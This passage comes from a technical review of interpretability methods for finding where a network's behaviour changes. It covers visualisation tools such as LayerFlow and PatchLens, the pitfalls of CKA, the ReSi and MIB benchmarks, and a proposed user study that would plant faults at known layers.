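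The tool also colours points by several measures of quality, including two new ones. For each point, it compares the members of its original cluster with an equal number of its closest points on the map:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) and false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP).

False positives (FP) are points near a word on the map but outside its original cluster, and false negatives (FN) are cluster members that are not near the word on the map. True positives (TP) and true negatives (TN) are the points that the map correctly places near the word and away from it. Suppose a word's cluster has 10 other members among 100 other points, and 8 of the word's 10 closest points on the map belong to the cluster. The false negative rate is 2/10, or 20%, but the false positive rate is only 2/90, or about 2%. A low false positive rate is therefore weak evidence that the map preserves small clusters.

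To help users interpret a cluster, LayerFlow labels it with a common property, such as a part of speech, and calculates the label's certainty as

(share of all points with the label that are in the cluster)² × (share of the cluster that has the label)².

If 8 of a cluster's 10 words are nouns and there are 16 nouns in total, the certainty of the label "noun" is 0.5² × 0.8² = 0.16. The label describes most of the cluster but doesn't distinguish it from the rest of the map, because half the nouns are outside the cluster.

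LayerFlow has an option to move clusters vertically so that the bands between layers don't overlap. This works against the tool's purpose because it distorts the distances between clusters. The paper acknowledges the distortion but justifies it as a way to make changes of neighbourhood easier to see.

The evaluation used BERT, a language model from 2018. A computational linguist had a ten-minute introduction and then explored three words with several meanings:

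| Word | What the maps showed | What the checks showed |
|---|---|---|
| strike | Three clear clusters with aligned UMAP, poorly separated ones with PCA | Neighbour lines supported the aligned UMAP clusters and often crossed between the PCA clusters |
| cell | Aligned UMAP placed biological, prison and political cells close together | The quality score was low because the clustering step had merged the three, although the map kept them apart |
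| post | Aligned UMAP showed distinct clusters even in the early layers | Most points in the early layers were very similar, and neighbour lines crossed between clusters |

An analyst who saw only the map for "post" could have concluded that BERT separates the word's meanings from the start. The warning for "cell" was itself misleading, which the linguist discovered only by comparing several displays. The researchers also reproduced a known result with "active". In BERT's middle layers, uses before a noun ("active volcano") separated from uses after a verb ("is still active"), and the clusters matched those in the original space.

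Three visual analytics experts liked the design, though the feedback included a request to explain the quality scores more clearly. The study is small, and without a comparison group it can't show that the warnings reduce wrong conclusions.

### Why CKA can fall when little has changed

CKA is computed in the original space, so it avoids the distortions of a flat map, but a few extreme inputs can dominate it. For two layers with one unit each, CKA is the squared correlation between the units' activations. If five inputs give activations of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in both layers, CKA is 1. Changing the third activation in one layer from 0 to 10 lowers the score to 0.11, and changing it to 100 lowers it to about 0.001, even though the activations for the other four inputs are unchanged.

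Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived the general rule for linear CKA. They compare a layer with a copy in which one group of inputs has moved away from the rest. As the distance grows, CKA approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²] × √D,

where ρ is the smaller group's share of the inputs, m is that group's original average and D is the effective number of dimensions. All positions are relative to the average of the whole layer. For one outlier among 10,000 inputs, the first factor is only about 0.0001.

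The researchers tested this on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. In the last layer before the output, they moved the representations of one class of images away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations fell towards zero, yet the same linear classifier still sorted over 90% of the images correctly in both. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA, but only when it was moved very far.

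### Why CKA can stay high when behaviour differs

CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, even if the network's answer depends on others. Suppose a layer has two unrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and only the one with the smaller variance determines the label. Deleting that coordinate still leaves a CKA of 0.99995 between the original and altered layers. If both coordinates had the same variance, the score would be 0.71. Many transformers have outsized coordinates, which is one reason to compare plain CKA with a version that first rescales every coordinate, as Ciaperoni and colleagues did for some of their fine-tuned models.

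Davari and colleagues also compared a normally trained network with one trained on random labels and one not trained at all. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, although the filters were very different and probes showed that they weren't equally useful. One likely reason is that images with similar pixels produce similar activations in early layers whatever the weights are. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions that even within one network, high CKA means two layers arrange inputs similarly, not that one copies the other.

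In one test, Davari and colleagues retrained a network to keep its outputs but change its grid of CKA scores between layers. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers look similar, and to 85.4% when they made them look as different as possible. They could also make the grid resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot with almost no loss of accuracy. In the version with similar layers, the retraining had moved part of one class away from the other images, much as one would expect from their formula.

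Networks aren't normally trained to produce a particular CKA grid, and the researchers say they don't want to cast doubt on CKA in general. But extreme inputs also occur naturally. The researchers cite earlier work that traced large blocks of similar late layers to a few dominant images. Those blocks had once been taken as a sign of redundant layers.

The number of inputs also affects how stable a similarity score is. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models and found that linear CKA stabilised at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. These figures may not apply to language models, but they are a reason to recalculate a score based on 150 prompts, like the one for the bad medical advice, with different random subsets.

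### ReSi: 24 measures on six tests

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 24 similarity measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets. They used six tests in which they had reason to expect some representations to be more alike than others. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for networks that process graphs.

Three of the tests are directly relevant to locating a change. The first checks whether similarity falls as two layers of a network get further apart. The second checks whether networks with less similar representations also give less similar outputs. In the third, networks are trained with different shortcuts to the right label, and the test checks whether the measure can be used to identify which networks learned to rely on them. The table shows results for BERT on film reviews and ResNet-18 on photographs.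 The results are correlations for the first two tests and a detection score for the third, and 1 is the best result for each.

| Measure | Layer distance, BERT | Layer distance, ResNet-18 | Output difference, BERT | Output difference, ResNet-18 | Shortcuts, BERT | Shortcuts, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Distance correlation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
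| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | 1.00 | 0.11 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

Distance correlation compares the distances between all pairs of inputs in the two representations. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of points to fit the other and measures the remaining mismatch. Jaccard similarity here measures how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap between the two representations. PWCCA is one of the older correlation-based scores.

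PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly but largely failed on ResNet-18, so success on one kind of network is weak evidence that a measure will work on another. CKA ordered the layers well in both, but its correlations with differences in output were only 0.48 and 0.30. A large drop in CKA is therefore weak evidence of a large change in behaviour. The networks in that test differed only in their random seeds, and the correlation could be stronger for models that differ more.

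A measure could score perfectly on ReSi's test of layer distance by putting all the layers in the right order, yet still show the largest jump in the wrong place and so miss the diverging point. ReSi's other tests use only representations from the last hidden layer, so their results may not hold for middle layers. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models and Jaccard similarity for image models. However, distance correlation did much better than Jaccard similarity at ordering the layers of ResNet-18, an image model.

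### Checks before naming a layer

A user can run t-SNE or UMAP with five or more random seeds and several neighbourhood sizes, and discard any split that appears only occasionally. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a split is real, because all the runs share the method's distortions. PCA has no seed to vary, so the user can instead check further components and different samples of inputs.

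The next check is to measure the suspected split in the original space. For two groups at one layer, the user can divide the average distance between members of different groups by the average distance within groups. A ratio of 1.02 gives little support to a wide gap on the map, while a ratio of 3 gives considerable support. The neighbourhood hit, the score that Rauber and colleagues used on their maps, is also useful when calculated from the original distances, because averages can hide a few stray points. The user can repeat either calculation at every layer and plot the results as a curve without aligning any maps.

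A similarity score is best checked by adding a measure that works differently, such as neighbour overlap alongside CKA, and recalculating both without the few inputs furthest from the average. If CKA drops at layer 20 only when three unusual prompts are included, those prompts need to be explained before the layer. If the two measures disagree, the reason may be something that one of them ignores. For example, when a whole class moves away intact, neighbour overlap stays the same but CKA can fall sharply.

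Control inputs show how large a difference to expect when nothing important has happened. Yun and colleagues used harmless image changes as a control, and Ciaperoni and colleagues used a placebo model. Suppose an attack moves an image's representation at layer 12 by 1.8 times the typical distance within its class, and random noise of equal size moves it by 1.7 times. Layer 12 would be sensitive to almost any disturbance. A layer where the attack moves the representation by 1.2 times that distance and noise moves it by 0.2 times would be a better candidate for where the behaviour changes, even though the attack has a smaller effect there.

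## Testing the tools with users and with known answers

Checks on maps and scores help an analyst decide whether a pattern exists in the network. Four other kinds of evidence help determine whether people draw correct conclusions from a tool.

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A scenario written by the tool's designers | Susan's questions in ActiVis | The tool can display a pattern that suggests a plausible explanation |
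| Comments from experts | The three Facebook employees who tried ActiVis | People can operate the tool and find it useful or confusing |
| A controlled comparison between tools | Parallel Embeddings and TensorBoard Embedding Projector | One tool gives better results than the other on the chosen tasks |
| A test where the right location is known | A network trained to contain a particular circuit | How often a method or a user finds the right place |

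Most of the tools described so far are supported only by scenarios and comments. A controlled comparison is stronger evidence, but it can only compare speed, effort or opinions if its tasks have no right answers. A test where the true location is known can measure correctness, though researchers usually run such tests on algorithms, without users. Some evaluations fit none of these four types. AEVis's evaluation scored patterns across many images but involved no users and no known location, and the nine students in ChannelExplorer's evaluation could only agree or disagree with one another about the layer.

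### PatchLens: a workshop and a controlled study

PatchLens began with the workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who ran the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B from a Python notebook. Lincroft and colleagues report that nine of the ten who finished the exercise found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One student gave the model the opening of a "roses are red" poem and saw near-rhyming fragments such as "aroo" in the middle layers, before the model settled on a rhyme. But the students couldn't tell how general their findings were, and one called the logit lens "only a partial view".

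Ten other philosophy students then tried the first full version of PatchLens. Nine of them rated it on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their average score was 51.9, below the usual benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. In response, the team moved more of the guidance into the tool.

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned them to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide that runs GPT-2 in the browser and explains the parts of a transformer. After exclusions, 61 people remained. Each person used the assigned tool, then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text and rated their own understanding and experience.

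| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 11 | 3 |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 3 | 13 |

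The knowledge result is inconclusive. PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.20 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Because the detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the same chance of detecting a 1.22-point difference would require about 200 people. The interval makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely, but it is consistent with a sizeable advantage for Transformer Explainer.

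Lincroft and colleagues claim neither a difference nor equivalence. They attribute the result partly to the test, since a question phrased in one tool's vocabulary can penalise people who learned the same idea in other words. One question depended on the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. Without that question, the gap was still 0.91 points out of 12, so the question accounts for only a quarter of the difference. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in AI at the start, and participants weren't tested before the session, so how much they learned is unknown.

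The difference in mental demand is clearer. Cliff's δ compares every PatchLens user with every Transformer Explainer user:

δ = P(PatchLens rating higher) − P(PatchLens rating lower).

The difference was −0.38 in favour of PatchLens, with an interval from −0.61 to −0.12. Ratings of usability, engagement and comprehensibility also leaned towards PatchLens, but their intervals included zero. Both tools scored below the usability benchmark, with PatchLens scoring 59.1.

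The tools' designs probably explain much of the difference in prompts. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial supplies 18 examples and suggests that users try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. Many PatchLens users change the content of the tutorial's questions, for example by replacing a favourite colour with a favourite pet. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that whether people explore depends more on the kinds of question they have learned to ask from using a tool than on what the tool lets them do.

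The 13 questions cover topics such as why a chatbot can state a false fact with confidence. None is about a layer, a logit lens grid or the result of a patch. One participant spent a long time on patching and said, "I don't think I got it to work". The study shows that non-experts will run experiments on a model's internals, but it didn't measure whether they interpret the results correctly.

### ELIA and ConceptViz

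*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web tool with three analysis pages. One shows which words of a prompt influenced the output, another compares the prompt's representation with those of known tasks, and the last traces features through the layers. A second AI model writes an explanation next to the charts.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates used all three pages. From their ratings and interviews, Eidt and Feldhus report a clear preference for interactive views over static ones. A three-dimensional map of tasks received the top median score of 5 for clarity, while the heat map of influential words received 3 for ease of use. But these views show different analyses, and the paper elsewhere calls the heat map interactive too, so the ratings can't separate the effect of interactivity from that of content. That would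 require testing an interactive and a static version of the same analysis.

ELIA's study measured correctness with three multiple-choice questions per page. Students classed as experts averaged 100%, intermediates 98% and novices 95%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score (0.30, p = 0.23) and suggest that the tool reduced barriers for beginners. The evidence for this is weak. Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, so experience could make little difference to the scores, and with 18 people a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant. No group answered the questions without the tool or without the written explanations. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context.

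A user can understand an explanation and still be misled if it is wrong, so ELIA checks each claim in its explanations against the data. On the page about influential words, 181 of 204 claims passed. Some of the checks are lenient. One explanation stated that the early layers encode the basic elements of the text, and the checker approved this partly on the grounds that it is a well-established general principle. A check that relies on a general principle could approve the same claim about a model whose early layers do something else.

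Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, address the choice of layer more directly. Their tool searches sparse autoencoder features in the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features per layer. The user types a concept, and the tool compares it with short AI-written descriptions of the features. It then ranks the layers by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest descriptions each one contains, and averages the three ranks:

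average rank = (rank₁₀ + rank₁₀₀ + rank₁₀₀₀) / 3.

This ranking depends on the descriptions, so an inaccurate description can lead the user to the wrong layer. To catch such errors, users can test a feature on their own text and then strengthen or weaken it to see how the model's output changes.

Twelve students with experience of language model research had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then 20 minutes to explore a concept of their choice. They gave the tool average ratings between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5, including 4.58 for the view that recommends a layer. Li and colleagues don't report which features the students chose in the first task, whether they agreed, or whether the choices were correct. This study measured satisfaction and ELIA's measured comprehension, but neither measured whether users had found the right layer.

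Users often rate such tools highly. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 42 people designing chatbots saw a display that predicted the chatbot's personality from the model's internal activity, and they rated the display's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. People can rate a display highly even when it leads them to a wrong conclusion, if they don't discover the error.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

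Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare localisation methods without human users. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has four main tasks:

- completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, known as indirect object identification
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states
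- answering school science questions from a dataset called ARC

The benchmark has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding variables. A circuit is a set of connected components that performs a task, including the connections between them. The benchmark uses the models GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

In the circuit track, a method ranks the model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones and replaces the activations passing through all the others with activations from a contrasting prompt. If m is the model's preference for the correct answer, the faithfulness of circuit C is

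f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(full model) − m(∅)],

where ∅ means that every connection carries the replacement. If m is 4 for the full model and −4 with everything replaced, a circuit that gives 2 has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75. One that gives 6 has a faithfulness of 1.25, because it has left out parts that work against the correct answer.

Methods are easier to compare across many circuit sizes, so the benchmark calculates two areas:

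CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

where k is the share of connections in the circuit, from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that perform the task as well as possible. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the full model, and its best value is 0. CMD is more relevant to finding a fault, since the components that work against the correct answer are then the ones an analyst wants to find.

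Both scores give little weight to small circuits. The benchmark tests circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the connections, but those with up to 10% cover only a tenth of the range of k. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 2%, and 1 from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be about 0.03, among the better results on the benchmark, even though its smallest and most precise circuits fail completely.

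The most accurate way to rank connections should be exact patching, which replaces one connection at a time and measures the effect. This needs a separate run for each connection, so attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients instead:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a,

where a is an activation on the original prompt and a′ is the same activation on the contrasting prompt. This is a straight-line approximation, which can be poor if the change in the activation is large. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. With it, attribution patching performed best overall in the circuit track.

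### When the true circuit is known

Nobody knows the complete true circuits of the four language models, so the circuits found in them are scored on faithfulness, which measures only how well a circuit reproduces behaviour. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a small network to perform the name task with a circuit they had specified in advance. For this network, they report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one should score about 0.5.

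| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
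| Information flow routes, without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The CMD scores in the table are all for the name task. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 but ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also point out that testing connections one at a time can miss their combined effects. Information flow routes, which looks for components whose output resembles the next one's input, did poorly on the behaviour measure but found the known circuit about as well as one of the best attribution methods.

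The comparison is limited because the columns cover different networks, and the random ranking's score of 0.44 suggests that small differences in AUROC may be noise. Even so, a good CMD is weak evidence that a method has found the right connections. CMD also favours methods that use contrasting prompts as replacements, because it uses them too.

### Finding a variable in a layer

In the other track, which is closer to finding a layer, a method has to show where the model stores an intermediate variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The benchmark then copies that part of a layer from one run to another and checks whether the answer changes as it should if the variable is stored there. For example, adding the units produces a carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the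 percentage of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

The best of the original methods was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in a layer that make these swaps work as predicted. For the position of the correct option in the colour questions, the results on Llama were:

| Method | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% | 91% |
| Selected neurons | 66% | 73% |
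| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58% | 65% |
| Whole vector | 46% | 68% |

In this track, Mueller and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features no better than ordinary neurons. The gap between the average and the best layer also shows how much the choice of layer matters. For the carried 1 in addition, DAS reached only 65% at Llama's best layer and 35% at Gemma's, which was no better than chance. The carry variable comes from the researchers' hypothesis about how a model adds, so it is unclear whether DAS failed or the models don't use a carry.

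This track also leaves out every example the model gets wrong. It tests whether a method can find the source of correct behaviour, and a method that does this well might still fail to find where an error begins.

### Results since the first benchmark

A shared task later in 2025 invited other teams to improve on these scores. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that combining several methods raised CPR. On GPT-2's name task, for example, a combination of four methods scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team did well on CMD by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. But this approach did worse than plain attribution patching on Llama's colour questions, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly the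 best.

In the variable track, two extensions of DAS that let the search for a variable use non-linear functions raised the average score for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can find variables the model doesn't have, much as a powerful probe can learn the task itself. The extension that the team tried on the carry didn't help, scoring 53% compared with 54% without it.

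In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that their gradient-based method RelP had the best CMD for Llama 3.1 on three of five tasks, and the second-best on the other two, when compared with the original benchmark's results.

In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues showed how backup heads can reverse a ranking of heads by importance. In GPT-2, the primary heads, which copy the right name to the output, have backups. When the researchers replaced each group's activations separately, the backups seemed more important, with an effect of 0.74 compared with 0.14 for the primary heads. They then repeated the test while holding later components at their original values so that these could not compensate. The primary heads now had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

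Their method, JuntaLearner, accounts for such interactions by learning which sets of components have the largest joint effect. They also add two scores to the benchmark's. "Kill" is the share of the task's performance that disappears when the circuit is replaced, and "net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average of max(0, kill on each other task).

If replacing a circuit removes 90% of a model's ability to add and 60% of its ability on every other task, net is only 0.3. The circuit is necessary for addition but consists mostly of parts that many tasks use. On the benchmark's public test data, JuntaLearner scored better on kill, net and CMD than the published circuits of *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), another method that learns its ranking. On the name task in GPT-2, the *Matryoshka attribution* circuits exceeded the full model's performance, which improves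 their CPR score but worsens their CMD score.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested whether people find the layer where a fault was planted more often, or faster, with a visual tool than without one. The studies of PatchLens, ELIA and ConceptViz involved users but had no known location for them to find. The benchmark has known answers, but it doesn't involve users. The experiments with planted backdoors had controls and a known behaviour, but they tested how well methods recover that behaviour, not whether people can find the layer responsible.

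Studies of tasks other than finding a layer show that researchers can measure whether users are right. In *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025), eight graduate students used two tools for comparing object detectors, and the researchers scored their answers for accuracy. A corrected calculation showed that the study needed more participants. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments where people studied explanations of an image classifier's decisions, then predicted its output on seven new images. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students marked the concepts that an image classifier should not rely on.

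Researchers could plant a fault at a known layer by fine-tuning only that layer's weights until the model makes a particular kind of error. Participants would have to work from activations, because subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's would reveal the layer immediately. One group could use the visual tool and the other a plain table of distances between the two models' representations at each layer. Some models should have no fault, to show how often participants name a layer when none is faulty.

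Guessing would identify the exact layer of a 24-layer model about 4% of the time, and come within one layer about 12% of the time. If 50% of people found the right layer with the table and 70% found it with the visual tool, a study that gave each person one fault to locate would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
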